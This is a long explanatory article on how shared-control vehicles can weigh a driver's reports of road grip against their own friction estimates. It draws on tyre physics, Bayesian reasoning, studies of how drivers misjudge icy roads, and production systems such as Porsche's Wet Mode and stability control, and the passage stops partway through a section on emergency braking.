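# When the driver is wrong about the road: how shared-control vehicles should weigh human reports of surface conditions against their own estimates

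## Road grip, shared control and the kinds of things a person can tell a car

In a shared-control vehicle, a person and an automated system influence the vehicle's motion at the same time. Each relies on an estimate of how slippery the road is, and the two estimates can differ. A driver may mistake an icy road for a dry one, tell the vehicle it is dry, and repeat this after the vehicle has measured low grip. How much weight the vehicle should give the driver's report depends on tyres and statistics as much as on who is in charge.

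Misjudging the road is most dangerous on black ice, a thin clear layer that drivers can hardly tell from bare asphalt. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* cites 3,944 black-ice accidents in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, with 95 deaths, a death rate about 1.7 times that of traffic accidents in general.

### The friction coefficient

Engineers express grip as the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest horizontal force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the load pressing the tyre down. When all four wheels brake, the car's maximum deceleration is μ times g, the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²). A car on a road with μ = 0.8 can lose at most about 7.8 m/s of speed every second.

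Typical friction values come from repeated braking tests on real roads. Lajewski (2022), in *Friction Potential Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, reports a German campaign of over 4,000 short full-braking tests. The median was about 0.9 on dry asphalt and about 0.65 on wet asphalt, though a few wet readings were as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.95. Values on snow and ice ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, evaluated 2,080 brake tests on a route around Berlin (quite possibly part of the same campaign) and found 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and 0.53 to 0.85 on dry cobblestones. Even when a driver correctly reports that the road is dry, the friction value can therefore vary by a factor of two.

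The sources disagree on the friction coefficient of ice. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola, in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, put it at about 0.20 for hard ice, even with studded tyres. *A fuzzy system for detection of road slipperiness in Arctic snowy conditions* gives 0.1 to 0.15 for black ice and 0.21 to 0.22 for fresh snow, but those numbers come from moving a block over the surface, which is quite different from braking a car.

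Part of the disagreement comes from the ice itself. Salted water freezes into a softer layer than clean water. In their slides, Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola put the friction coefficient (μ) below 0.20 for a millimetre of hard ice and probably above 0.40 for a millimetre of soft, salted ice. They also photographed two neighbouring roads at the same time, in light snow at about −6 °C. In the wheel tracks of one, μ was below 0.40, while on the other, which had received somewhat more salt, it was over 0.60.

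What μ does to a stopping car follows from energy. The brakes have to remove the kinetic energy mv²/2, and friction can do work at a rate of μmg per metre, so the braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the braking distance is about 31 m at μ = 0.8, 84 m at μ = 0.3 and 252 m at μ = 0.1, not counting the distance covered while the driver reacts. At the 31 m mark, where the car on the dry road has stopped, the car on ice is still doing about 75 km/h.

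Because μ is in the denominator of the stopping distance, the same error matters far more when μ is low. If μ is estimated at 0.9 but is really 0.8, the car needs an extra 3 or 4 m to stop. If it is estimated at 0.2 but is really 0.1, the car needs an extra 126 m. Cornering speed is less sensitive to μ, since the highest speed through a bend of radius R is √(μRg). For a radius of 100 m, that is about 101 km/h at μ = 0.8 and 36 km/h at μ = 0.1.

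### How a moving car estimates grip

Lajewski sorts the methods into two families. Effect-based methods measure how friction affects the car's motion. Cause-based methods detect things that change friction, such as water or snow on the road, and infer μ from them.

Most effect-based methods start from slip, the mismatch between a tyre's rolling speed and the car's speed, as a fraction of the car's speed. A braking tyre turns a little slower than the car's speed would require, and a tyre driving the car turns a little faster. As slip grows, the force between tyre and road rises almost in a straight line, then levels off to a peak at roughly 20% slip. The height of the peak gives μ.

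But ordinary driving happens at the bottom of this curve. A car going straight at constant speed needs only enough force to overcome drag and rolling resistance, and almost any surface can provide that. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, point out that the wheel-speed sensors in today's production cars cannot resolve the tiny slip this produces. Some researchers have tried to estimate μ from the slope of the first, straight part of the curve, but their results conflict. Lajewski's review describes one group that measured a steeper slope on wet asphalt than on dry, and another that based its method on the opposite assumption.

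Methods that use the bent part of the curve have a firmer physical basis, but they only work when the tyre is using much of its available grip. Lajewski cites fits to tyre measurements on snow in which keeping the error below 10% required using more than 65% of the available grip with perfect data, and more than 90% with realistic noise. On dry asphalt, 65% means braking at about 5 m/s², which passengers would find uncomfortable.

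Ice is easier to detect by braking. At μ = 0.1 the tyres reach their limit at about 1 m/s², half of the 2 m/s² that Lajewski treats as comfortable braking. On a good road, braking at 2 m/s² shows only that μ is at least 0.2. A mistaken report that the road is dry is therefore easy to test, provided that the car brakes at all.

Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, compared several current friction estimators on one simulated drive over patches of different friction. Standard online filters, which update μ as the car moves, missed the true value by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, more than the difference between ice at 0.1 and snow at 0.3. Versions that ignored a tyre whenever its slip was too small to distinguish from noise had errors between 0.10 and 0.14. Ojala's own method, which processes the recording after the drive, had an error of 0.05. The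 simulated driving was deliberately aggressive because all the methods would have had little information without hard braking and steering, and Ojala expects worse results from natural driving.

The uncertainties in that comparison are more worrying than the errors. An estimator should provide a margin along with its value, and a margin of one standard deviation should contain the true μ about 68% of the time. For two of the standard filters, it did so only 8 or 9% of the time. A vehicle that relied on such a filter would overrule a driver who was right, because the filter's margin was far too narrow. The versions that disregarded lightly loaded tyres had margins that were too wide, containing the true value nearly 90% of the time.

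Hariharan and colleagues addressed the cruising problem directly. They trained two classifiers to label short stretches of data as "grip" (dry or damp) or "slip" (snow or ice), using wheel speeds, torques, accelerations and steering from about 30 hours of mostly mild driving in one type of electric car on winter tyres. The classifier that did better on slippery roads correctly identified 92% of the slip cases and 98% of the grip cases. Its output lags by around three seconds, or 67 m at 80 km/h. The study did not cover wet roads. The training and test data came from overlapping windows of the same drives, a weakness the researchers acknowledge, so the 92% is probably too high.

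They also mention that when no estimate is available, emergency-braking systems compute the time to a collision as though the road were dry, to avoid false alarms. Such a car already behaves as if it had accepted a person's report that the road is dry.

Cause-based methods need no braking, and cameras are the obvious sensor for them. *VLM-CASE* (2026) is a driving system built on a neural network that handles both images and text. The network classifies the surface as dry, wet or snowy, and the software looks up a single μ for that class, tuned beforehand in a driving simulator. This leaves out the variation within each class, so the system would probably have assigned the same μ to Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola's two snowy roads.

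Software can classify road surfaces from images with high accuracy. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Khan and Ahmed that distinguished dry, snowy, and wet or slushy roads in roadside camera images with at least 97% accuracy on validation data, though ice was not among the classes. Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024), in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, instead trained a network to predict friction directly from Finnish roadside camera images, using optical friction sensors for reference values.

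Those optical sensors analyse how much water and ice lie on the surface. When Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola mounted one on a car and compared its grip readings with those from hard braking, the two differed by about 0.05, though the sensor read too low on very thick ice and packed snow. They warn that a more random set of roads would widen the gap. Darkness and bad weather badly degrade optical sensing, according to *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification*, and black-ice accidents cluster in the early hours of winter mornings.

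Sound can help detect water on the road. *Detection of Water on Road Surface with Acoustic Vector Sensor* found that traffic on a wet road is noticeably louder above 2.5 kHz but no different up to about 1 kHz, so the low band can serve as a baseline for the high one. One carmaker already uses sound to detect wet roads. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) adds sensors that monitor how the tyre tread deforms.

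Combining camera-based and slip-based methods can make grip estimates settle faster. *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an estimator that uses camera output to adjust how quickly the slip-based estimate changes. It settled in about half a second, while the slip-based estimate alone took a long time to settle when the tyres were lightly loaded.

Information can also come from outside the car. Connected vehicles could share their friction measurements, which is how Ojala intends his maps to be used. Lajewski combined road weather stations, rain radar and vehicle data, and correctly identified what was on the road more than 90% of the time. With road-surface measurements added, the remaining risk of exceeding the available friction was 1.9%, of which 1.5 percentage points came from misclassifying ice and snow.

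However good its sensors, a slip-based method measures only the road under the tyres, but the car has to plan for the road in front of them. Lajewski calculates that at around 100 km/h, a car needs a friction estimate for the road more than 100 m ahead to slow down in time. A person looking through the windscreen may see a shaded bend or frosted bridge before any tyre reaches it. People often misjudge what they see, but their reports can contain information not yet available from the wheels. So if a driver says "it is dry" just after the car has measured low grip, the report and the measurement may both be correct, but for different stretches of road.

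### Sharing control, trading it, and helping from a distance

Where a person's judgment enters the system depends on how the person and the car divide the work. The standard distinction comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), quoted by De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when the steering wheel pushes gently back towards the middle of the lane and the driver can push against it. They trade control when they work on the task at different times, as when the car steers itself on the motorway and the driver takes over at the exit. Warnings do not count as shared control, since the human still decides and acts alone.

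One car can do both. In an example from de Winter and colleagues, a driver with a guiding steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which holds the distance to the car in front, shares the steering and trades the speed. (Readers who go to the literature should be careful. The introduction to Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, attaches the two names the wrong way round.)

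The guiding steering wheel is "haptic" shared control: both parties push on the same physical device, and the driver feels the disagreement. The alternative is to mix the two inputs in software. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula:

u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

Here u_h is the human's input, u_c is the computer's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The human drives alone at λ = 1, and the computer does at λ = 0. Suppose the car is approaching a bend with λ = 0.5. The computer calls for braking at 2 m/s² and the driver calls for none, so the car brakes at 1 m/s². That may be a poor compromise if the driver is staying off the brake only because he thinks the road is dry. The formula averages the two actions without accounting for the belief behind the driver's.

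Remote assistance is a third arrangement. When a driverless vehicle cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a person at a distance and continues to drive itself. The person can give a wrong answer but does not steer.

"Operator" is a convenient word for the person in all of these roles, whether driver, passenger or remote assistant.

### Preferences, commands and surface reports

Operators tell vehicles different sorts of things, and a vehicle that confuses them will go wrong even if its friction estimate is good.

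"Drive faster" expresses a preference, and the operator is the authority on what they want. Measurements from the tyres cannot show that preference to be mistaken, though the vehicle may still decline if going faster would be unsafe.

"Go" is a command, which raises the questions of whether this person has the right to give it and whether the vehicle should carry it out. A command is neither true nor false, although it often rests on a belief that is one or the other.

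Unlike the other inputs, a surface report such as "It is dry" makes a claim about the road that is true or false whatever the operator wants, and that a measurement can support or contradict. The measurement requires a loaded tyre or a good view of the surface, and it must concern the same stretch of road as the report.

In practice the three arrive together. "Speed up, it's dry" expresses a preference and gives a report as the reason for it. If the car then measures μ = 0.15, that counts against the report but not against the preference for arriving sooner, which the car can still respect on the next dry stretch. A press on the accelerator is harder to interpret because it could express any of the three.

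Designers should treat a driver's surface report as evidence, which requires a rule for how much weight to give it. If they treat it as a command, the car will calculate for a dry road whenever the driver says it is dry, and its braking distances will be wrong if the driver is mistaken. If they treat it as a mere preference, the car may discard the one thing the driver knew about the next bend.

### Combining two uncertain numbers

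The simplest such rule comes from Bayesian statistics. Let the vehicle's belief about μ before a measurement, the prior, be a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀. A new reading z arrives, with measurement noise of standard deviation s, meaning the assumed spread of such readings around the true value. The belief afterwards, the posterior, is again a bell curve, with

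m₁ = (m₀/σ₀² + z/s²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/s²)

1/σ₁² = 1/σ₀² + 1/s²

The quantity 1/σ² is called the precision. The new mean is an average of the old mean and the reading, each weighted by its precision, and the new precision is the sum of those two precisions.

Suppose a car's camera suggests a wet road, so the car starts with a friction estimate of μ = 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20. When it brakes, tyre slip indicates 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The precisions are 25 and 100, so the reading gets four times the weight of the prior. The posterior mean is (25 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.30) / 125 = 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. At 80 km/h, the expected braking distance rises from 42 m to 70 m.

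A careful designer would plan for more than 70 m. The car needs about 93 m if the true μ is one standard deviation lower and about 56 m if it is one higher, so overestimating μ changes the distance more than underestimating it by the same amount. Lajewski argues for this reason that an automated car does not need the exact value of μ if it has a reliable lower bound.

The designer has to judge how large to set the noise s. If s is enormous, the reading has no effect. Ojala made some of the filters disregard lightly loaded tyres this way, by raising the assumed noise variance to 10¹⁸. A surface report can go into the same formula. "It is dry" becomes a reading of perhaps 0.8, and s represents how far people who say "dry" tend to be from the truth.

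Two features of the rule matter a great deal when a reading is a person's report. First, the rule assumes that the errors of successive readings are independent, so it would treat an operator's repeated report as several independent readings. Second, the posterior standard deviation depends only on σ₀ and s, so the estimate has the same uncertainty whether the two sources agree or contradict each other. In the example above, the margin would still have been 0.09 if the tyres had indicated 0.60, in perfect agreement with the camera.

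## How well drivers judge slippery roads, and what one report is worth

Choosing the noise s for the report "it is dry" requires data on how well drivers judge road conditions. Researchers in Finland and Sweden have collected such data since the 1990s by questioning drivers on winter roads and watching them drive in simulators. Most of their findings suggest that drivers judge road conditions poorly.

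### Drivers' answers compared with instruments

Later Finnish work often cites a 1994 field study by Heinijoki, who asked drivers to place the road they were on in one of four classes (slippery, fairly slippery, fairly grippy, grippy) and compared their answers with measurements. *Kelitiedotuksen kokeminen ja vaikutukset* (Kilpeläinen and Summala, 2002), a Finnish report on how drivers perceive road-weather information, states that 25.5% of Heinijoki's drivers rated the road two or three classes grippier than it measured. An error that large is only possible on roads in the two most slippery classes, so the share among drivers on those roads must have been at least 25.5%, and higher if some of the interviews took place on roads in the other two classes.

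*Effects of weather-controlled variable message signing on driver behaviour* (Rämä, 2001) cites the same study as finding that only 14% of drivers on slippery roads called the road slippery, while more than half considered the friction normal.

A later comparison had no better results. *Driver assessment of road weather conditions and road weather information* (Sihvola, 2009) reports interviews with 308 Finnish drivers from the winter of 2007–2008. Three quarters of the interviews took place at service stations and the rest at the roadside, where police had already measured the drivers' speed by radar. The interviewers aimed for days when poor conditions were forecast and chose places close to automatic road weather stations, so that the drivers' assessments could be compared with the stations' data. Few of the drivers were novices. About a fifth were driving heavy vehicles, more than half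 made the same trip at least once a week, and 95% had already driven more than 20 km that day.

About half of the drivers rated the surface slippery or very slippery, and about half rated it non-slippery or almost non-slippery. The split did not depend on the weather station's reading. When the station registered a slippery road, one driver in three said it was almost non-slippery, and some said it was not slippery at all.

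Taken literally, that makes the answers worthless as evidence, since drivers are equally likely to give them on a slippery road and a good one. This is probably too harsh, because a station measures a small patch of road, while a driver judges the whole stretch behind him. Sihvola uses this point to defend drivers who called a good road slippery, since there may have been slippery spots away from the station. A driver can also truthfully say "grippy" about a road that is icy at the station.

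Kilpeläinen and Summala found drivers somewhat more perceptive in their own survey. They collected questionnaires from 1,460 drivers at 17 service stations in the winter of 2001–2002 (about a third of the people they approached refused). They ran records from nearby weather stations through a set of if-then rules, developed in Sweden, that sorts road conditions into ten types of slipperiness. Drivers' ratings differed far more between the types than chance would produce, but the effect was small. The reported test statistic (F = 9.75, with 8 and 948 degrees of freedom) implies that the type of slipperiness accounted for about 8% of the variation in the ratings.

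The ratings were relatively high when snow was falling on ice or frost. Kilpeläinen and Summala find this easy to understand, because drivers can plainly see falling snow.

The same survey gives reason for caution about using forecasts to judge whether drivers are right. Drivers' overall assessments of driving conditions correlated only weakly with the official classifications, at 0.27 for the road administration and 0.24 for the meteorological institute. But the two agencies' classifications also correlated with each other at only 0.24. Each agency classified the worst conditions expected anywhere in a province, one over six hours and the other over 24, while drivers were judging a particular road.

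### Why ice passes for asphalt

In a Swedish experiment from the 1990s, researchers at VTI, the national road and transport research institute, simulated a road in one summer condition and five winter conditions, each with a different level of friction. Drivers' speed in summer differed significantly from their speed in every winter condition, but did not differ significantly between the winter conditions. Their position in the lane did not differ significantly between any of the six. The researchers concluded that drivers choose their speed mainly by what they see, and that they are very poor at evaluating friction.

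A simulator can reproduce only part of what a driver feels when a car begins to slide, so the experiment may understate what people learn by feel on a real road. One of the experiment's two aims was to check whether the simulator was realistic enough for this kind of work. Speed is also an indirect measure, because a driver might notice that one winter road is slicker than another and not slow down.

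Still, the conclusion fits the order in which drivers get their clues. *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, a literature review, lists four: the look of the road environment, the weather, the sound of the tyres, and the sliding and skidding of the car. Sliding is the best evidence of these, but it comes last because a cruising car uses very little of its grip.

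Rämä makes the same point about feedback. Driving too fast for the surface usually has no immediate consequence, and the driver finds out about the low friction too late. Someone who misjudges an icy road on the way to work every day for a month will most likely arrive safely each time, and those trips, about twenty of them, will seem to confirm his judgment.

People also tend to keep their first impressions. Rämä cites psychological experiments from the 1960s onwards in which people revised their beliefs too little after each new observation. This matters most when friction drops in the middle of a trip, as on a coastal stretch or a bridge with black ice, because the driver formed his opinion on a dry road and will tend to keep it.

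So the dangerous errors tend to be overestimates of grip, and they occur where ice looks like ordinary road. Sihvola's interviews show that drivers also underestimate grip, but those errors do less harm.

Drivers' speeds support this. According to Rämä, average speeds on slippery roads are only about 4 km/h lower than in good winter conditions. At μ = 0.1, slowing from 80 to 76 km/h shortens the braking distance from 252 m to 227 m. To stop within 31 m, the braking distance from 80 km/h on a dry road, the driver would have to slow to about 28 km/h. Kilpeläinen and Summala cite Finnish measurements in which speeds on very slippery roads were as high as on fairly slippery ones, or even higher. This suggests that drivers don't feel the difference and that the most slippery roads may look harmless to them.

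How much danger this adds is uncertain. Rämä cites Finnish estimates that the risk of an injury accident is 20 times as high on icy roads as on dry, bare ones, and a Norwegian estimate of only 2.5 times for snowy and icy roads combined. According to the literature review published by VTI, such winter estimates are few and unreliable.

Much of this evidence is 20 or 30 years old, and newer studies do not seem to have replaced it. *Do road users adjust their driving behaviour*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, notes that recent studies of weather and driving behaviour appear to be scarce, and relies on a review of work from the 1990s and early 2000s. It concludes that drivers do slow down in bad weather, but that the higher crash risk shows they don't adjust enough. Drivers now have better forecasts on their phones, but black ice is no easier to see than it was in 1994.

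### Whether a warning corrects the driver

If drivers judge a road by its appearance, a car that detects low friction could warn them. *Effects of road surface appearance and low friction warning systems on driver* (2009) tested this with 75 people in an advanced driving simulator. The route had ice that drivers could see and ice that looked like dry asphalt. Three groups drove with different designs of a low-friction warning, and a control group had no warning.

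Without a warning, people drove more slowly on the slippery segment that looked icy than on the segments that looked dry. With a warning, they also slowed down on the segment that looked like asphalt. A display that recommended a speed generally produced the lowest speeds, and it also ranked highest for trust among all the drivers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants the car and the driver to agree about the road. But a driver can follow a recommended speed while still convinced that the road is dry. The experiment's speed measurements therefore show that drivers complied, not whether they agreed.

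On real roads the effects are smaller. Rämä found that Finnish roadside signs that switch on when the road is slippery reduced the average speed of freely moving cars by 1 to 2 km/h. Lowering the posted limit from 100 to 80 km/h in bad conditions reduced average speed by 3.4 km/h in winter. The variable limits worked best when the bad conditions were hard to see, because the warning then gave drivers information they lacked. The traffic centre usually knows that the road is slippery by the hour before road crews start work. Rämä quotes a Swedish estimate that the accident risk in that hour is 12 times what it was 12 hours earlier.

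Drivers in Sihvola's interviews who had received road-weather information rated the road as more slippery than the others did. At the roadside site, they drove 5 km/h slower when the forecast was for poor conditions. Some of that gap probably arises because people who worry about safety may both check the forecast and drive more slowly.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Effects of variable message signs for slippery road conditions* reports interviews with 114 drivers who had passed one of the slippery-road signs. Their answers suggested that the sign made them look for evidence of danger and test how slippery the road was. A driver who has done this knows more about the road, so his next report deserves more weight than his last.

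### What one report is worth

Suppose a car has to choose between normal speed and a cautious speed, and its driver says "it is dry". The road is either icy or dry. Three numbers settle what the report is worth, and all three are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- Before anybody speaks, the chance of ice is 20%.
- On ice, a person says "dry" 30% of the time and "ice" 70% of the time.
- On a dry road, a person says "dry" 95% of the time and "ice" 5% of the time.

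The first number is reasonable for winter. Kilpeläinen and Summala report that the Swedish classification rules, applied to three winters of data, indicated no slipperiness 79.5% of the time, which leaves about 20% for slippery conditions of all kinds. The second number is more favorable to drivers than Heinijoki's results, in which more than half of those on slippery roads called the friction normal.

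Picture 100 such roads. Twenty are icy, and drivers call six of them dry. Eighty are dry, and drivers call 76 of them dry. That makes 82 reports of "dry", six of them wrong:

P(ice | "dry") = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76) ≈ 7.3%

The report has cut the chance of ice by nearly two thirds, to 7.3%. Whether that justifies normal speed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Driving at normal speed on ice may end in a crash, while driving cautiously on a dry road wastes a few minutes. Assume that the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second. If p is the chance of ice, the expected harm is 100 × p at normal speed and 1 × (1 − p) with caution. Caution is the better choice whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%, so the car should stay slow at 7.3%.

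The factor of 100 is easier to judge in minutes. Covering 10 km at 50 km/h instead of 80 takes four and a half minutes longer. A designer who picks 100 therefore treats one fast run over 10 km of ice as being as bad as seven and a half hours of needless delay, even though most such runs would end without a crash. Some designers would pick a higher number. The driver's single report would justify normal speed only if the factor were below about 13.

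An "ice" report is much stronger evidence than a "dry" one, because drivers often miss ice but seldom report it on dry roads. They report ice on 14 of the 20 icy roads and on four of the 80 dry ones, so an "ice" report raises the chance of ice from 20% to 14/18, or 78%. A report multiplies the initial odds of ice, here 0.25 (one to four), by its likelihood ratio, which is how often drivers give that report on icy roads divided by how often they give it on dry ones. The ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, for "dry" and 0.70/0.05, or 14, for "ice".

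How much of this survives if the assumed error rates are wrong? The table keeps the 20% starting chance and varies the driver.

| Says "dry" on ice | Says "dry" on a dry road | Chance of ice after "dry" | Chance of ice after "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% | 95% | 7.3% | 78% |
| 50% | 95% | 12% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The third row is closest to Heinijoki's drivers. In the last row, the chance of ice stays the same whatever the driver reports, which is what Sihvola's result would mean if the weather stations had been right about every road. Even when the careful driver in the first row reports a dry road, the chance of ice does not fall below 1%. For a report to lower it that far from 20%, a driver could call an icy road dry no more than 3.8% of the time.

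The driver's report can still change the decision. If the chance of ice starts at 2%, as it might on a mild afternoon, one "dry" report from the driver in the second row lowers it to 0.6%, and normal speed becomes the right choice. With these numbers, a "dry" report changes the choice from slow to normal speed if the starting chance is between 1% and about 3%, and an "ice" report changes it from normal speed to slow if the starting chance is between 0.07% and 1%. On a road that is already suspect, neither report changes the choice between normal speed and slow, although a 78% chance of ice would be a good reason to go even slower.

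Given these figures, entering "dry" as a bell-curve reading of μ = 0.8 also has a weakness. In a bell curve, small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors in both directions are equally likely. A driver who says "dry" is usually about right and occasionally wrong by 0.7, always by overestimating the grip. A designer would do better to represent the report as a distribution with two peaks, a large one near 0.8 and a small one near 0.1, and to allow for the small one when planning the braking distance.

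### When the driver says it again

If the driver says "dry" three times, software that counts each statement as independent evidence multiplies the odds of ice by 0.32 each time. The chance of ice falls from 20% to 7.3%, then to 2.4%, and then to 0.8%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the car speeds up, although nobody has learned anything about the road since the first statement.

The error is in the second ratio. It should compare how often a person who has already said "dry" would say it again if the road were icy with how often he would say it again if it were dry. If both reports come from the same glance, he would nearly always repeat himself in either case, so the ratio is close to 1.

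Suppose that 95% of repetitions restate the last answer and 5% follow a fresh look at the road, with the original error rates. A driver who has said "dry" will then say it again 96.5% of the time on ice and 99.75% of the time on a dry road, a ratio of 0.967. The second and third statements lower the chance of ice from 7.3% to 7.1% and then 6.9%. Reaching 1% would take more than 60 repetitions.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that each look has a new chance of spotting the ice. Suppose the 30% error rate exists because three in ten icy roads look exactly like dry asphalt. Everyone who looks at those roads will make the same mistake, so even if the driver looks ten times and asks every passenger, the chance of ice will not fall below 0.06/(0.06 + 0.80), or 7.0%. A camera in the car would often fail on the same roads, so a camera and a driver who agree that the road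 is dry shouldn't count as two independent reports either.

A repeated report does add information if it reflects something new. If the car has travelled two kilometres since the last report, "still dry" is a first report about a different stretch of road, and the software should combine it with the chance of ice on that stretch, which is higher on a bridge or in a shaded dip. A repeated report also adds information if the driver has since seen another car slide or heard a forecast. The software can tell these cases apart only if it records where and when the driver made each report, and preferably what the driver based it on.

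A driver's change of mind deserves full weight, because people tend to cling to their first opinion and a driver who abandons it has probably seen something new. In the example where 95% of repetitions are restatements, a driver who has been saying "dry" can switch to "ice" only after looking again. The full ratio of 14 therefore applies to the switch, which raises the chance of ice from 7.3% to just over 52%.

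The most useful new evidence comes from testing the brakes. Suppose a driver who brakes firmly reports good grip 2% of the time on ice and 95% of the time on a dry road. One report of good grip after the first "dry" report then lowers the chance of ice to about 0.2%, well below the threshold. Pilots' reports on slippery runways are a different kind of evidence from a glance through a windscreen because the pilots have just braked on those runways. In a car, however, the wheel sensors measure the same braking that the driver feels, so software that uses the measured slip and then adds the driver's impression as a separate reading counts one event twice.

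The sensors may also disagree with the driver. A "slip" result from the classifier that Hariharan and colleagues built has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.02, or 46 at best. Starting from 20%, it raises the chance of ice to 92%. If the driver then says "dry", the chance falls to 78%, which is still far too high to justify speeding up. But if the software treated each repeated "dry" as independent evidence, its estimate would fall below 1% at the seventh. A driver irritated with a slow car could say "dry" that many times within a minute, and would probably do so sooner if he were more certain of his mistaken judgment.

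## Who has the final say in cars on the market

Drivers of current cars rarely tell the car in words that the road is dry. They are more likely to show that they think so by selecting a sportier mode or switching off stability control. Carmakers have therefore already had to decide what should happen when a driver's choices conflict with the car's measurements.

### Porsche's Wet Mode

Porsche detects wet roads by sound, with a system it introduced on the 911 sports car presented in 2018. Acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings pick up the spray from the tyres. Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* contrasts them with a windscreen rain sensor, which reacts to drops on the glass and so misses water left on the road after a shower. Sand and pebbles also hit the wheel housings, but the system ignores them because they produce a different pattern of frequencies, according to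 *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine Christophorus.

Once the sensors detect enough water, the car automatically makes its stability and traction systems more sensitive, so that they intervene earlier. A message beside the rev counter also recommends a driving programme called Wet, which the driver can select or ignore.

When the driver selects Wet, the engine responds more gently to the accelerator and the gearbox shifts up earlier. The rear spoiler extends from 90 km/h, and the all-wheel-drive model sends more power to the front axle. Wet does not limit engine power or top speed. August Achleitner, who headed the 911 series for many years, warns drivers not to treat it as insurance for driving too fast in very wet conditions.

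Porsche thus lets the car's own estimate determine how early the protective systems step in, and lets the driver determine how lively the car feels. This is sensible, given the consequences of each possible mistake. If the sensors wrongly detect water, the stability system intervenes a little early on a dry road, and most drivers will hardly notice. If the driver wrongly dismisses the advice, the accelerator stays sharp on a wet road, but the more sensitive stability system can still correct a slide.

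Neither half of Porsche's system slows the car, though, so the driver still chooses the speed. With the median friction values from Lajewski's braking tests, a car at 130 km/h needs 74 m to brake to a stop on dry asphalt and 102 m on wet. A driver who thinks a wet road is dry will choose a speed suited to the shorter distance.

While Wet is on, the driver cannot select Sport or switch the stability system off. Porsche mentions no such lock for drivers who ignore the car's recommendation to use Wet, so they can apparently still switch the system off. This is an odd gap in the design, because they are more likely to be wrong about the road than drivers who accept the recommendation.

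### Modes that depend on the driver's judgment

Porsche suggests that drivers select Wet mode by hand on snow-covered roads, because its acoustic sensors detect water and cold, dry snow throws up little of it. Porsche's *Against the tides* (2019) confirms that the driver can select the mode at any time. Other carmakers offer a dedicated mode for snow or slippery roads.

A driver who presses such a button is reporting that the road is slippery as well as asking for a gentler accelerator. If he is wrong and the road is dry, the car feels sluggish. If he leaves the car in its normal mode on a slippery road, the driven wheels spin more easily when he accelerates, and the traction system has to control the spin.

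The second mistake is worse and more likely. Drivers won't select snow mode for black ice that looks like asphalt. They will use it mainly on roads that look wintry, where they slow down anyway, as drivers did in the simulator experiment with visible and invisible ice.

A carmaker could still use the button as evidence. Pressing it is strong evidence, like a spoken report of "ice", and would be a good reason to make emergency braking and stability control more cautious. Not pressing it is weaker evidence than even a "dry" report, since many drivers probably never touch the button on any road. Treating normal mode as the driver's assurance that the road is dry would therefore be a mistake.

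### Why stability control needs no surface report

Electronic stability control acts on the car's motion rather than on a judgment of what the surface is. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025), which reproduces the American standard FMVSS 126 with Canadian edits, defines such a system without mentioning friction. The system must be able to brake the wheels individually to turn the car, adjust the engine's torque, determine the yaw rate (how fast the car's heading changes), estimate how far the car is sliding sideways, and monitor the driver's steering.

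The software compares the turn the driver is steering for with the turn the car is making. For a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and front wheels at an angle δ, the radius R of a slow turn follows from

tan δ = L / R

At speed v, a car that followed this circle exactly would have a yaw rate of

r = v / R = v · tan δ / L

The standard calls it oversteer when the car turns faster than this and understeer when it turns more slowly.

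Suppose a driver enters a bend with a radius of 200 m at 80 km/h. The expected yaw rate is 22.2/200 = 0.111 radians per second, or about 6.4 degrees per second. On ice with μ = 0.1, the tyres can sustain a yaw rate of only μg/v, or about 2.5 degrees per second, so the car turns at less than half the rate the driver is steering for. The software responds to that difference, typically by braking the inner rear wheel, which pulls the nose of the car into the bend, and by reducing engine power. It would respond the same way if the cause were gravel or worn tyres, and it does not use the driver's opinion of the road.

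However, stability control acts only after the car has started to deviate, and it cannot create grip. At μ = 0.1, the highest speed through that bend is 50 km/h no matter how the software distributes the braking, so the car in the example will run wide unless it slows sharply. An accurate report of ice from the driver a few hundred metres earlier could prevent this.

The standard also requires the car to respond to the driver's steering. In the main test, the steering wheel turns sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate must be no more than 35% of the peak it reached after the wheel changed direction, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. But a car of up to 3.5 tonnes must also have moved at least 1.83 m sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of the steering. Without this condition, a manufacturer could pass the test with a car that barely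 responded to the wheel.

### Emergency braking that allows for snow

Emergency braking is harder to separate from friction, because the software has to determine when to start braking. It uses the time to collision, the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which it is closing. Production systems assume a dry road and have typically started braking when this time falls to between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds.

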